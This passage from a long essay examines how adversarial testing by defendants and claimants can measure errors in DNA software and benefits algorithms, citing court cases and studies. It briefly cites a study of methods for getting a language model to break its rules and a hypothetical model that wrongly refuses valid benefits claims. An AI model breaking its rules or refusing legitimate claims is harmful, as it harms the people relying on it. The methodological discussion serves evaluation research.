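Researchers who compare language models have long argued about tests made from inputs that a model gets wrong. By 2021, models scored so highly on many of the standard benchmarks used to rank them that further improvement was hard to measure. Some researchers responded with adversarial filtering, which keeps only the questions that a chosen model fails to answer.

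Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, objected that a model can score well on such a test by being different instead of better. If the test contains only items the adversary got wrong, a new model can do well by making its mistakes on items the test leaves out. Filtering can also remove every item that tests a skill the adversary has mastered, so the test no longer represents the task.

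Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, looked for these effects with 18 models and four sets of questions. In one set, which asked whether one sentence followed from another, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After the team filtered that set with the strongest adversary, no model scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The models' ranking changed with the choice of adversary, and filtering tended to hurt a model most when the adversary was built on the same base model. The filtered sets also had a higher proportion of questions on which human annotators disagreed.

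Later findings are mixed. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes multiple-choice legal questions filtered until the model Haiku 4.5 could answer only 20% of them from the options alone. GPT-5.6, which wasn't used in the filtering, still got 52% right that way. But *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) reports that models ranked in almost the same order when the researchers varied how strongly a question had to provoke bias to be included.

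Most of this objection concerns rankings, which a court rarely needs. Ortiz's judge had to decide whether to trust one version of STRmix on one kind of sample. The judge did not need to know whether TrueAllele would have done better, so a test that compared the two unfairly could still have been informative.

The objection does apply if someone uses the test to compare systems. Suppose defence lawyers collect 100 mixtures that one version of STRmix gets wrong, and the developer later announces that a new version gets 80 of them right. The new version may be better, or it may have replaced those 80 errors with errors on mixtures outside the collection. To find out which, the developer would have to run both versions on mixtures that nobody had chosen for their results.

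It also applies to error rates, but testers can sometimes correct for a deliberately difficult sample. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, show that a system's overall performance is the sum of its performance at each level of difficulty, weighted by how common that level is:

overall error = Σ<sub>h</sub> p(h) × error(h)

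A program's overall error rate depends on the share of cases at each level of difficulty. Suppose a defence test contains 90 hard mixtures and ten easy ones, and the program errs on 10% of hard mixtures and 1% of easy ones. Its overall error rate on the test is 9.1%. If only a tenth of casework is hard, its error rate in casework is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 1%, or 1.9%. A defendant whose sample is a hard mixture would still be right to cite the 10% error rate.

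The correction works only if the testers picked mixtures at random within each level. If they picked the hard mixtures because the program failed on them, reweighting won't recover the true rate.

If a claimant's adviser searches for files on which a language model disagreed with a caseworker, many of the files found will probably be ones on which caseworkers would also disagree with each other. Testers should have several caseworkers judge each file without seeing the model's output before counting the disagreements as errors.

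### How hard the tester searched

A failure rate can also depend on how many chances the system had to fail. If a system gives a wrong answer with probability p each time it runs, the chance of at least one wrong answer in K independent runs is

1 − (1 − p)<sup>K</sup>

Suppose a language model wrongly refuses a valid benefits claim 1% of the time. If testers run the claim 100 times and count any refusal as a failure, the model has a 63% chance of failing the test. But if the agency runs each claim only once, the claimant faces a 1% risk. The 63% figure would matter if the model wrongly approved a false claim 1% of the time and someone could submit that claim up to 100 times.

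Chouldechova and colleagues found researchers mixing up these measures in published work. One study compared two ways of getting a model to break its rules and reported success rates of 89% and 31%. The higher rate was based on the best of 392 responses to each request and the lower rate on a single response, so the comparison could not show which method worked better.

Testers also learn as they go. Someone who notices that a program handles relatives badly will try more relatives, and the failure rate will rise although the program has not changed. Palia and colleagues point out that the observed rate depends on the attacker's knowledge, strategy and budget, and advise treating the results as evidence about the search that produced them. Bowman and Dahl object to adversarial benchmarks but see value in contests that compare how hard it is to find valid failures in different systems. A program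 that fails on a geneticist's third attempt is probably worse than one that withstands 3,000 attempts, if the geneticist is equally skilled and familiar with both.

Effort matters even more when the search finds nothing, because how reassuring a pass is depends on how likely the test was to catch a weakness, as the earlier Bayesian example showed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on testing AI systems, contrasts 50 testers who each spend an hour trying many kinds of attack with five experts who each spend ten hours on one kind. Both searches take 50 hours, but the broad one is more likely to find an obvious weakness somewhere, and the deep one is more likely to find a subtle weakness to the kinds of attack the experts chose. A court that knew only that 50 hours of testing had found no failures could not tell which sort of weakness the testing was more likely to have missed.

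Mistakes in scoring can distort the rate too. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula that, for a system with a true error rate e, becomes

observed error rate = s × e + f × (1 − e)

where s is the share of real errors that the scorers recognise and f is the share of correct outputs that they wrongly mark as errors. If e is 2%, s is 90% and f is 3%, the observed rate is 4.7%, and most of the apparent errors are the scorers' own. This is a greater danger for benefits decisions, which people have to judge, than for DNA mixtures of known make-up.

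To interpret a result, a fact-finder therefore needs to know:

- which version of the system the testers ran, and with what settings
- how they chose the inputs, and whether they had already seen any outputs
- how many inputs and groups they tried, including any they left out of the results
- how many times they ran each input, and whether one failure was enough to count
- when they decided to stop
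- who scored the outputs, and how often the scorers make mistakes.

For example, a defence expert might report testing 20 groups of 50 mixtures, with the groups all named in advance, and finding the most errors in mixtures of relatives, which had four. The expert then tested 200 fresh mixtures of relatives once each and found 11 false inclusions. The fact-finder can set aside the four errors, because the worst of 20 groups will often look that bad by chance. The fresh test gives an error rate of 5.5%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 10%. If the true rate were 2%, a result that bad would occur only about once in 400 such tests. If the expert had reported only "15 false inclusions involving relatives", the fact-finder would have known that the program could fail in this way, but not how often.

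## Access to the software, the data and the experts

The expert in that example ran 1,200 mixtures through the program. To do the same in a real case, a tester needs a running copy of the version the operator used, with the same settings. The tester also needs test data with known answers, enough time, expertise in both the software and the science, and freedom to report the results. One missing item can make the others useless. A defendant who has STRmix but no six-person mixtures of known make-up cannot measure how the program handles such mixtures. If an expert finds a fault but may not disclose it, the judge will not learn about it from the expert.

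A tester can measure error rates without source code, so it is not on the list, but much of the argument in court has been about it.

### What STRmix allows a defence team to do

STRmix's *Evaluation Software License Agreement* (2024) lets a defence team use the program free for a single case. An expert may install one copy on one device, but not on a cloud service. The copy stops working about 60 days after installation, and the user must buy a full licence to continue.

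The agreement allows the expert to run the program only on "Case data" and only with the settings that the laboratory established in its own validation study. The rule about settings is helpful, since a test with other settings might not reflect how the program performed in the case. The rule about data is a much bigger obstacle, because the more natural reading of "Case data" is the evidence and the profiles compared with it. But the agreement does not define the term, and a lawyer might argue that it includes mixtures made for the case.

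On that reading, Ortiz's expert could have rerun the data from the gun with a different number of contributors, but could not have run mixtures of DNA from six known people, as the case required.

The licence also forbids the expert to disclose the results of the evaluation, including any benchmark test, to anyone outside the defence legal team without the company's written approval. Read literally, this includes the judge, the jury and the prosecution. It also stops one defence team from passing its results to another, so each has to start again. The company may also end the licence at its sole discretion.

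STRmix has some reason to be careful, because it has commercial rivals and an untrained user could easily produce misleading results. The second risk is presumably why the licence requires users to seek expertise in genetics and statistics. Narrower terms could address both concerns by requiring testers to publish their settings and give the company time to respond, without letting it veto what a court hears.

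Sixty days is also short for a test that needs new samples, although the period begins only when the expert installs the program. In a New Jersey case, a prosecution filing said that the state police's validation of STRmix took two to three years and occupied at least five or six analysts. A defence test of one kind of mixture would be far smaller, but Keith Inman, a defence expert in the same case, estimated that just evaluating the data behind another laboratory's study would take six to eight months.

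### An opportunity to test in Anderson's case

Hunter Anderson's lawyers had access to more data. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identification, and the Pennsylvania State Police laboratory could not determine whether the DNA on the gun matched Anderson's. Cybergenetics then ran the data through TrueAllele, which linked Anderson to the gun. As Bove recounts, the government offered the defence use of a computer running TrueAllele, the profiles from the gun and from Anderson, and about 27,000 other profiles from a university laboratory. The defence also had access to the program's algorithm, material on the testing of its main components, and a log of changes to the source code.

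| What a tester needs | STRmix's defence licence | The offer in Anderson's case |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | One copy on one device | A computer running TrueAllele |
| Settings used in the case | The laboratory's validated settings | Not described in the opinion |
| Test data with known answers | Case data only | About 27,000 profiles, of unstated make-up |
| Time | About 60 days | Not described |
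| Expertise | The defence must find it | Two defence experts testified |
| Freedom to report | Defence team only, unless STRmix approves | Not described |

The offer might have allowed a proper adversarial performance evaluation. That depends on how many of the 27,000 profiles were mixtures like the one on Anderson's gun, and on whether the defence knew who had contributed to them. The opinion covers neither point.

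The defence also wanted the source code. The trial judge refused, and in March 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit agreed. Under Daubert, the federal standard for expert evidence named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, judges consider whether a method can be tested, its error rate, the standards that govern it, peer review, and whether the relevant scientists generally accept it. Judge Bove reasoned that anyone could test TrueAllele on DNA mixtures of known make-up. He thought it was enough that challengers "could run scientific tests" to try to show that the program did not work as the government's expert had described.

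The court also relied on tests by others. Prosecutors had identified 42 validation studies of TrueAllele, eight of them peer-reviewed. Cybergenetics had run the data from the gun through five programs made by others and got similar ratios. For the error rate, the court cited the 0.005% false-positive rate from the 2014 study with Virginia's forensic laboratory. It also noted the Cybergenetics founder's estimate that people interpreting DNA by hand make errors 2% to 6% of the time. The Virginia study covered 72 criminal cases, so its rate is an average over the mixtures those cases happened to involve.

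Nothing in the opinion indicates that the defence ran any tests. Bove describes an "opportunity to conduct tests" and lists things the defence could have done, but reports no results from the computer or the 27,000 profiles. A defence expert cited a software industry average of six errors per thousand lines of code, which the court dismissed because nobody had tied it to TrueAllele. The lawyers may have run tests privately and not mentioned them because they disliked the results.

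The court therefore treats the ability to test the software as evidence of reliability, whether or not anyone tests it. This is a reasonable way to separate science from guesswork, since a method that nobody could check would deserve little trust. But the ability to test is much weaker evidence of how often TrueAllele errs on a mixture like Anderson's. The ruling also disadvantages a poorly funded defendant, because an offer of access helps the prosecution even when the defence cannot afford to use it.

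Bove also suggested that the defence could have compared the log of changes with the readily accessible source code of other DNA programs. That would be a poor way to find mistakes in TrueAllele, because another program's code would not contain them. Testing is a better response to the demand for code. Bove wrote that it would let the defence find errors by people or software that affected the outcome.

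Other defendants could use that reasoning to ask for better access. If a court refuses to order disclosure of the code because the defence can test the program, the defence has a strong argument that it must be able to run tests on mixtures with known answers. STRmix's licence, on its natural reading, does not allow such tests.

### Pickett and the right to examine the code

Five years earlier, the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court had given a defendant more access in another case about TrueAllele, *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). According to *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021), by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, the court held that an independent expert could examine the source code before the hearing on whether to admit the evidence. The clinic had filed a brief supporting that position for Upturn, a nonprofit organisation concerned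 with fairness in technology. Several outside groups also discussed STRmix in their briefs, and STRmix (2021) disputed some of what they had written.

The two courts disagreed about whose expertise counts. In Pickett, the judges treated both computer science and forensic DNA analysis as relevant. They also recognised that correct results on validation samples do not rule out errors on other samples. In Anderson, the Third Circuit asked only whether forensic DNA specialists generally accepted TrueAllele. Bove saw no obvious limit to the defence's argument, since scientists in almost every field use software and computer scientists could claim a say in all of them.

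The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the courts answered different questions. The New Jersey court decided what a defendant could see while preparing to challenge the evidence. The Third Circuit decided whether the evidence was reliable enough for a jury, and Bove stressed that Daubert "is not a criminal discovery device". Other rules require prosecutors to disclose material they hold, including anything that favours the defence, but those rules help less when only a private company holds the code.

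### Reading code and running tests in Caneiro's case

The fullest argument over code and testing came in another New Jersey case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*. Prosecutors charged Caneiro with murdering four relatives in 2018 and relied on STRmix results from two laboratories, which had used different versions of the program. After twelve days of testimony and argument, Lemieux (2025) found STRmix reliable and refused to exclude the evidence.

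The defence had been able to examine the source code of both versions. Nathan Adams, one of the researchers who studied the five STRmix validation reports, spent three days on the older version in November 2022. He had expected to run the program while reading the code but could not build a working copy, even after STRmix's representatives supplied some documents he had asked for. He therefore could not confirm that the code he was reading had produced the results in the case. Paul Martin, a computer scientist, also ran into problems but resolved them by contacting the developer. Martin called the code "quite good", although he had looked closely at only parts of it and was not looking for bugs.

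Neither reviewer found a bug in the versions used in the case. Before the ruling, the defence had argued that the review was limited, regardless of who was to blame. Lemieux criticised Adams for not asking for more help during the eight months before he submitted his report, but accepted that passing a code review does not by itself make a program reliable. A partial reading over three interrupted days would probably have missed a subtle mistake, so the failure to find one is only weak evidence that there was none.

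STRmix's developers begin their case for testing with how mistakes in the program have been found so far. John Buckleton testified that users had reported coding errors, which the company calls miscodes and lists on its website. One user, Steven Myers of the California Department of Justice, found three by redoing the program's calculations in a spreadsheet. Buckleton described the known miscodes as minor and knew of none that had affected a criminal case. Lemieux concluded that testing on samples with known answers had revealed every coding error found to date.

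That conclusion goes a little further than the evidence Lemieux describes. Myers checked whether the program had calculated correctly, which someone can do without knowing who contributed to the sample. But Myers did not need to read the source code, so the example still supports the developers' main point. A commission of the International Society for Forensic Genetics took a similar view in 2016. It did not consider examining source code useful for finding facts in court, and thought that rigorous validation should reveal coding errors. It also said that developers should make the code available if a court asks, with protection for their commercial interests.

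The defence, New Jersey's Office of the Public Defender, argued in its *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2025) that neither approach was enough. It called for independent verification and validation, a process that engineers use for software whose failure could cause serious harm. Verification checks whether the software does what its written specification requires. Validation checks whether it meets the needs of the people it affects, which is broader than the accuracy study that a DNA laboratory calls validation. The people who do the checking should have no stake in the result.

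The Office of the Public Defender gave five reasons why tests on known samples could not replace this process:

- The tests may exercise only a small part of the code.
- Software can handle 1,000 inputs correctly and fail on the next. Mats Heimdahl, a software engineer who testified for the defence, compared a crane with the program that handles the boats it lifts. A crane that can lift 100 pounds can lift 10, but the program might fail on red boats or owners with long names.
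- There is no correct likelihood ratio, so a wrong figure can look plausible.
- Nobody can feasibly check all the calculations by hand.
- Most of the testers are developers, or laboratories that want to use the program.

The argument about unexpected failures is strongest when nobody knows what might trigger a mistake. Suppose a coding error affects one mixture in 1,000. A test on 200 varied mixtures would miss it about 82% of the time. If the error mostly affected mixtures of relatives, and occurred in one in 20 of those, a test on 200 such mixtures would almost certainly trigger it. Choosing inputs that resemble the evidence therefore helps to find coding errors too, as long as the error relates to a feature that someone thought to match.

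Plausible but wrong figures are harder to catch. If a mistake raised a true contributor's ratio from 10,000 to 100,000, an ordinary accuracy test would record a correct inclusion with or without the mistake. Myers's method could catch it, but the two sides disagreed about whether people could apply the method widely. The defence cited Buckleton's testimony that a single sample involves too many calculations for a person to check. Lemieux cited Buckleton's other testimony that STRmix writes out every step, and found that someone could check any output given enough time.

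Lemieux did not accept that STRmix needed independent verification. IEEE 1012, the engineering standard that the defence relied on, is voluntary and sets its strictest requirements for safety-critical systems. Lemieux distinguished STRmix from these systems because people may have no time to intervene when an autopilot or a nuclear reactor fails, whereas lawyers can question a DNA result and a jury can reject it. These safeguards work only if the lawyers can discover that something is wrong, which is much harder if the result looks plausible.

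The defence also argued that everyone affected by DNA software should have a say in the compromises its developers make, because prosecutors and police are the customers while defendants suffer from its mistakes. For example, STRmix runs eight searches side by side and calculates a score showing how well they agree. Its developers recommend accepting a score of up to 1.2, which saves computing time, although the score's inventors had recommended 1.1. The defence objected that defendants had had no part in choosing 1.2, but did not contend that the figure was wrong.

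Lemieux answered that Buckleton and a colleague had written STRmix for laboratories in Australia and New Zealand and could not have consulted everyone it might one day affect. That is a fair defence of how they developed it. An adversarial performance evaluation would not require such consultation, because a defendant can set a stricter limit for a finished program without having helped to design it.

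Code review, known-sample tests and independent verification each catch mistakes that the others can miss. For a defendant with one disputed sample, tests on similar samples give the most direct evidence of how often the program makes false inclusions. Independent verification would benefit every defendant, but a single defence team could not carry it out. The defence itself noted that verification and validation can take up to half the budget for building a piece of software. A developer or a public body is better placed to pay for it.

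### A defence lawyer runs the program

The most revealing test described in the Caneiro ruling did not require source code. Christopher Godin, one of Caneiro's lawyers, had trained to use STRmix and ran it on a laptop in court while cross-examining Danielle Reed, an analyst at the private laboratory Bode Technology. Using Bode's settings and data, Godin reproduced the laboratory's earlier results exactly.

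Godin then turned to a sample from which Reed had excluded one of the five family members by eye, without running that person's profile through the program. When Godin ran it, STRmix gave a ratio of 9,730 in favour of including that person. Reed at first feared she had made a mistake. After a break, she explained that she had excluded the person partly because of a site where STRmix had used a placeholder for an allele that might be missing. Bode's rules had allowed such exclusions at the time. The laboratory had since changed its approach, and Reed would no longer exclude the person.

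The demonstration exposed a disagreement between STRmix and the analyst, which Reed and the colleague who reviewed her work had missed. It did not expose a fault in the program, and the ratio was below the level at which Bode reports a result. Prosecutors thanked Godin, in their filing from New Jersey Courts, for showing that the program worked. Nobody could have found the disagreement by reading the code. Godin needed only the evidence, the laboratory's settings and a running copy of the program. STRmix's licence would allow all of these, although someone would still need the company's approval to show the result to a court.

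Most of the defence's experts had not done anything similar. According to Lemieux, Adams was the only one trained to use STRmix. Karl Reich, a forensic scientist, had never run it but said he would like to do some experiments. Heimdahl had studied the documents and considered a trial run unnecessary, which was part of the reason Lemieux gave Heimdahl's evidence little weight. Lemieux's criticism seems fair if an expert could have used the program and chose not to, but it would be unfair if the expert's licence ruled out the relevant experiment.

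### Findings that experts may not disclose

Confidentiality agreements can also damage an expert's credibility. In Caneiro's case, Adams hinted at serious flaws found in earlier reviews of STRmix but said that confidentiality agreements and court orders prevented him from describing them. Lemieux counted it against Adams that he had not reproduced the flaws in this case. Adams had declined paid work reviewing the newer version before the hearing. He testified that taking part in such limited reviews would make him feel "complicit" in the claim that they showed the program was sound.

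Similarly, one of Anderson's experts had examined part of TrueAllele's code for an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*, under an order restricting what he could disclose. Bove observed that the expert had identified no specific problem in that review, and that Anderson's lawyers had not asked the earlier court to relax the order. Bove took this as a further sign that the demand for all the code had little merit.

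Judges cannot give much weight to a flaw that nobody will describe, because an expert could easily exaggerate or invent one. They also cannot tell whether an expert who stays silent found nothing. An order letting experts report any flaw to a judge in private, with the company present, would remove this doubt and protect the code.

### What public defenders encounter

Few defendants get as far as a dispute over a protective order. Jin and Salehi interviewed 17 people in US public defence between December 2022 and August 2023 about software used as evidence. Thirteen were public defenders, and the others were scientists, technologists and a technology lawyer who worked with them. Some participants discussed a storyboard of a defender choosing difficult test inputs for a DNA program, an idea based on a proposal by Abebe and colleagues. Jin and Salehi found participants partly through their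 own contacts and did not interview judges, prosecutors, laboratories or developers, so the interviews show what obstacles can arise, but not how common they are or how the other side would explain them.

Defenders cannot test software if they do not know anyone used it. Several participants believed that police had hidden their use of face matching by mentioning in the file only a witness who had picked out the suspect. A laboratory report might contain a likelihood ratio without naming the DNA software that produced it, and a lawyer who did not recognise the wording would not know to ask about the software. One defender learned from an outside expert that the local laboratory was adopting such a program.

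Even lawyers who know about the software may have no chance to challenge it. Police often describe a face match as an investigative lead, and prosecutors then rely on a witness's identification at trial. Because the match is not evidence, the defence cannot ask for an admissibility hearing about it. One defender tried to persuade judges to allow such hearings anyway, mostly without success.

Some of the records testers would need did not exist. One participant asked a company for its bug reports and learned that it had none. Another said that police had to keep only a screenshot of the first eight of about 200 results from a face search. A tester could not use that screenshot to check whether a later search had reproduced the original one.

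Companies also refused to release information, citing trade secrecy, or released it on restrictive terms. One participant called a company's confidentiality agreements "truly bonkers". On a strict reading of those agreements, an expert who found a fault could not tell the court without the company's consent. STRmix's licence has a similar provision. Other information arrived just before trial. Delay is especially hard on defendants in jail, who may have to choose between a better defence and an earlier trial.

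Asking the laboratory to run the tests can also alert the prosecution. Some participants had no difficulty working with their local laboratory, but others said that laboratories told prosecutors about defence requests, or even asked for the prosecutors' permission. A prosecutor who learns what the defence is looking for can try to fix the weakness before trial.

This need for secrecy conflicts with good testing practice. A fact-finder can interpret a defence test much better if the lawyers named the groups in advance and disclosed every result, but lawyers may not want to reveal tests that didn't help their case. As a compromise, the defence could lodge a sealed test plan with the court. The plan would stay sealed unless the defence used any of the results, in which case it would have to disclose the plan and all the results obtained under it. For much the same reason, some states already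 let defenders ask a judge, without the prosecution present, for money to hire experts.

Participants said that when defenders came close to a serious challenge, prosecutors or companies sometimes withdrew the software evidence after a judge had granted access to it, or prosecutors offered plea deals too good to refuse. Either outcome may be excellent for the client, whose interests the lawyer has a duty to serve. But nobody then learns how the software would have performed, and the next defendant faces the same program with no more information. A withdrawal doesn't prove that the software was faulty, because prosecutors may have other reasons for it, such as saving time in a case they can prove without that evidence.

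### The shortage of experts

Participants considered experts essential for finding weaknesses and explaining them to judges and jurors. Many people who know the software well work for its developers or for government laboratories. The few independent specialists receive requests from all over the country. In one defender's area, the court did not pay experts until the end of a case, which deterred many of them.

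Public defenders are generally short of money and time. Jin and Salehi cite a national survey in which almost three-quarters of county-based public defender offices exceeded the recommended maximum caseload. A lawyer with hundreds of open cases is unlikely to design a test of 200 DNA mixtures, even under a generous licence. Offices that employed their own technical staff had a great advantage, and one defender described the difference as "night and day". This supports Abebe and colleagues' suggestion that defender offices should have technical staff, although most cannot currently afford them.

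The shortage also affects who does the research. In Caneiro's case, the defence objected that STRmix's developers had helped to write most of the studies of it. In a filing available from New Jersey Courts, the prosecution pointed out that independent groups had not been eager to spend the time, and asked, "If not them, then who?" The question was reasonable for past research, since compiling the results from 31 laboratories was a huge task. In future, a publicly funded team could run tests for many defendants and publish the results. The ban on disclosing benchmark results would first have to be lifted, at least for that team.

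### Proposed rules and legislation

Legislation or court rules could make access depend less on a company's terms. In August 2025 the US federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence for public comment, and the comment period closed in February 2026. When a party offers a machine's output without an expert witness, the rule would require the output to meet the same reliability standards as expert testimony. Several stages of rule-making remain, so the rule could not take effect before December 2027.

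A draft of the note explaining the rule mentioned whether the opposing party had enough access to the program to scrutinise it. A judge who followed that draft could ask whether a licence like STRmix's allowed any meaningful test. But the rule would make little difference in most DNA cases, because an analyst or a scientist from the company usually presents the result and the existing standards already apply. It would matter more if a party submitted a risk score or a language model's output without an expert to present it. Even then, the rule would let a judge exclude the output but would not require the developer to supply a copy of the program.

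The Justice in Forensic Algorithms Act, a bill in the US Congress, would prevent developers from using trade secrecy to withhold information from defendants, and would have NIST set standards for testing forensic software. As quoted by Jin and Salehi, the 2021 version covers software that uses an automated or semi-automated process "to process, analyze, or interpret evidence". That would include face matching and gunshot detection as well as DNA programs. The 2021 version lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2023, and a 2024 version lapsed in January 2025.

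Article 77 of the European Union's AI Act lets public authorities that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, request the documentation that the Act requires for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include many used in policing and public benefits. If the documents are not enough to show whether someone has breached fundamental-rights law, the authority can ask the regulator to organise a technical test. A person refused a benefit has no right under this article to order a test or choose its inputs, but could ask an equality body to request one and suggest which cases to include.

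## What tests by defendants, claimants and workers have found

Nobody appears to have published a full adversarial performance evaluation, in which the harmed party chooses the inputs, the error measure and the pass mark. Abebe and colleagues defined the procedure in 2022 but did not try it on a real program. Defence teams may have run such an evaluation and kept the results private, either because of a licence like STRmix's or because the results did not help their client.

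Several known cases come fairly close to this kind of test. In some, people on the harmed side chose inputs and ran the system, or had someone repeat its calculation. In others, they reanalyzed the operator's records or read the program's code. Nobody set a pass mark in advance. Most of these cases became known because someone found a fault, so they are good evidence of what can go wrong but poor evidence of how often it does.

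### A hidden function in New York's DNA software

The most detailed test was of the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), the program that produced the ratio of 133 in Mayer Herskovic's case. New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed FST and used it in about 1,350 criminal cases between 2011 and the start of 2017. The state's Commission on Forensic Science had approved the program based on the office's own validation study. In that study, the office compared 439 two- and three-person mixtures with their contributors and with 1,246 non-contributors, and reported a false-inclusion rate of 0.03%.

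The laboratory began using FST on cases in April 2011 but soon found a problem with its mathematics, took it offline and rewrote part of the code. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, staff ran a "performance check" on the new version before using it on cases again. They did not repeat the full validation study or tell the commission. A senior member of the laboratory later said in an affidavit that the commission did not need to know because the change had not affected the program's method.

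For over five years, the laboratory refused to let defence experts examine FST. In 2016, federal judge Valerie Caproni ordered it to give the source code to Kevin Johnson's lawyers. Police had found two guns in an apartment where Johnson was staying, and FST had given ratios of 156 for one gun and 66 million for the other.

The defence experts, including Nathaniel Adams, reran some of the laboratory's validation samples on their copy of the program. For a sample labelled "pen B", they got a different likelihood ratio from the one in the validation study. They traced the difference to a function that removed a locus from the calculation whenever the frequencies of the alleles in the evidence at that locus added up to at least 97% in any of four population groups. The laboratory had not mentioned the function in its publications, and the program did not tell users when it had removed a locus.

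FST calculates a ratio for each locus and multiplies the ratios together, so removing a locus has the same effect as giving it a ratio of 1. This hurts the defendant if the true ratio was below 1 and helps if it was above 1. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (Buckleton, Bright and colleagues, 2022) gives Adams's figures for the three loci that the program had removed from pen B as 0.53, 3.13 and 1.33. Their product is about 2.2, so removing all three cut the overall ratio by about half, which would have helped a defendant.

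In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) ran FST on the laboratory's own 439 mixtures, once with the function switched on and once with it switched off. The team included Adams, Dan Krane and two people from New York public defence organisations. They found that the function removed data from 104 of the mixtures (23.7%). They then compared 40 of the affected mixtures with 700 people who had not contributed to them.

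| People compared with the mixtures | Comparisons | Errors with function off | Errors with function on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributors | 1,245 | 255 false exclusions | 257 false exclusions |
| Non-contributors | 28,000 | 23 false inclusions | 23 false inclusions |

The function barely changed the number of errors, but it changed who was affected by them. With the function on, five results for non-contributors, involving four people, became false inclusions, while about as many other false inclusions disappeared.

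Matthews and colleagues concluded that the function skewed results towards false inclusion, based on all four ratios that FST calculates for each comparison, one for each population group. But the laboratory reported only the lowest ratio, and the team's figures for that ratio do not show the same skew. On the laboratory's verbal scale, which runs from "limited" to "very strong" support for either side, the function moved 43 results for non-contributors towards inclusion and 73 towards exclusion.

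The false-inclusion rate in this test was 0.08%, higher than the 0.03% in the laboratory's study. The function does not explain the difference, because the rate was the same with it switched off. A more likely explanation is that the team tested only mixtures that triggered the function, and these mixtures may be harder than most.

Buckleton and colleagues, who include STRmix's developers, examined the same results and thought the function's effect was undesirable but small, and concluded that it did not systematically help the prosecution. *Examination of Aspects of the Probabilistic Genotyping Tool* describes a separate test of the function on three-person mixtures, using a near copy of FST. On average, removing a locus favoured the defendant if the locus showed six alleles and the prosecution if it showed five. Removal also usually helped defendants with rare alleles and often hurt those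 with common ones. A defendant with common alleles could therefore have had a good reason to object to the function even though it did little harm on average.

The evidence that the laboratory changed its program without telling its overseers is much stronger than the evidence that the change made the program biased. Later accounts have tended to merge these two claims. Criminal Legal News' *Probabilistic Genotyping on Trial* describes the function as supporting the prosecutor's hypothesis. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026), in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof*, write that it was "later shown to overestimate likelihood of guilt". The published figures support only the narrower claim that the function overestimated that likelihood for some people.

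In October 2017 Judge Caproni unsealed the code at ProPublica's request. The laboratory did not oppose the release and said it stood behind FST's science, although it had already replaced the program. That week, state judge Mark Dwyer excluded FST results from two gun cases, as he had from two others in 2014. Dwyer doubted that scientists generally accepted the program, especially since no other laboratory had adopted it and New York's had stopped using it. Almost all other judges had admitted its results.

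Corey Pickett's lawyers also cited FST as an example when they asked for the source code of a different program, TrueAllele. Cen and colleagues consider the example important to the lawyers' success.

### One recalculation in Arkansas

FST's testers ran thousands of comparisons. In Arkansas, lawyers exposed a fault by asking an expert to work out the result for one person.

Arkansas's Medicaid programme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes, pays for carers so that disabled and elderly people can live at home. Until 2016, nurses decided how many hours of care each person needed. The state then adopted an algorithm that used about 60 items from an assessment to put people into categories, each with a set number of hours. The Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that federal officials had approved a reorganisation of the programme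 on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. State officials also said the old system was open to favouritism.

Many people lost a large part of their care. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020) describes how Bradley Ledgerwood, who has cerebral palsy, had his allowance cut from 56 hours a week to 32, although his condition had not changed. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by a lawyer who fought the cuts, says they affected about 4,000 of the 8,000 people in the programme. The state said that a substantial share had gained hours, but recipients argued that it could not produce figures for those who gained hours or those who lost them.

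Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in 2016. In court, its lawyer Kevin De Liban asked Brant Fries, a University of Michigan professor who had helped to develop this family of algorithms, whether he could work out the right category from a person's assessment. Fries did this for Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs. After a break, a lawyer for the state admitted that the state had been using the wrong calculation and said it would restore Jacobs's hours.

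The company that supplied the software had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes. Fries later told the state that this had disadvantaged about 19% of people in the programme. He did not consider it an error, since New York used the same version and the choice between versions was close. The company had also coded cerebral palsy incorrectly, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly gave them too few hours. Its president accepted that this was the company's mistake.

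The state had done little to check the system beforehand. De Liban told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*, 2026) that the state had not projected how large the cuts would be. According to Upturn's *Comments on Medicaid administration technology*, the state also introduced the system without input from the people it would affect. The appeals process did not reveal the faults either, as it is hard to show that a result is wrong without seeing how the program reached it. Of 196 people who appealed before the federal court ruled, only nine won, mostly on procedural grounds.

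Some of De Liban's other criticisms were weaker because nobody had tested them. He argued that catching pneumonia could reduce a person's hours by moving them into a different category, which Fries denied. A paired test, with pneumonia added to a real assessment, could have settled this. De Liban also said that people whose condition had not changed received very different scores from one assessment to the next. Fries replied that studies suggested this was rare. Two assessors could have checked by scoring the same people separately.

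The lawyers won their cases without relying on an error rate. The federal court ruled that the state had introduced the system without adequate notice and explanation. The state then gave people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment and resumed using the algorithm. The lawyers also won unanimously in the Arkansas Supreme Court, and the legislature eventually told the state to stop using the system to allocate home care.

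Correct coding would not have restored everyone's hours. The algorithm determined how much care one category should receive compared with another, but state officials decided how many hours to give each. Testing could show whether the program put Jacobs in the right category, but not whether that category's hours were enough.

### Reworking the operator's records

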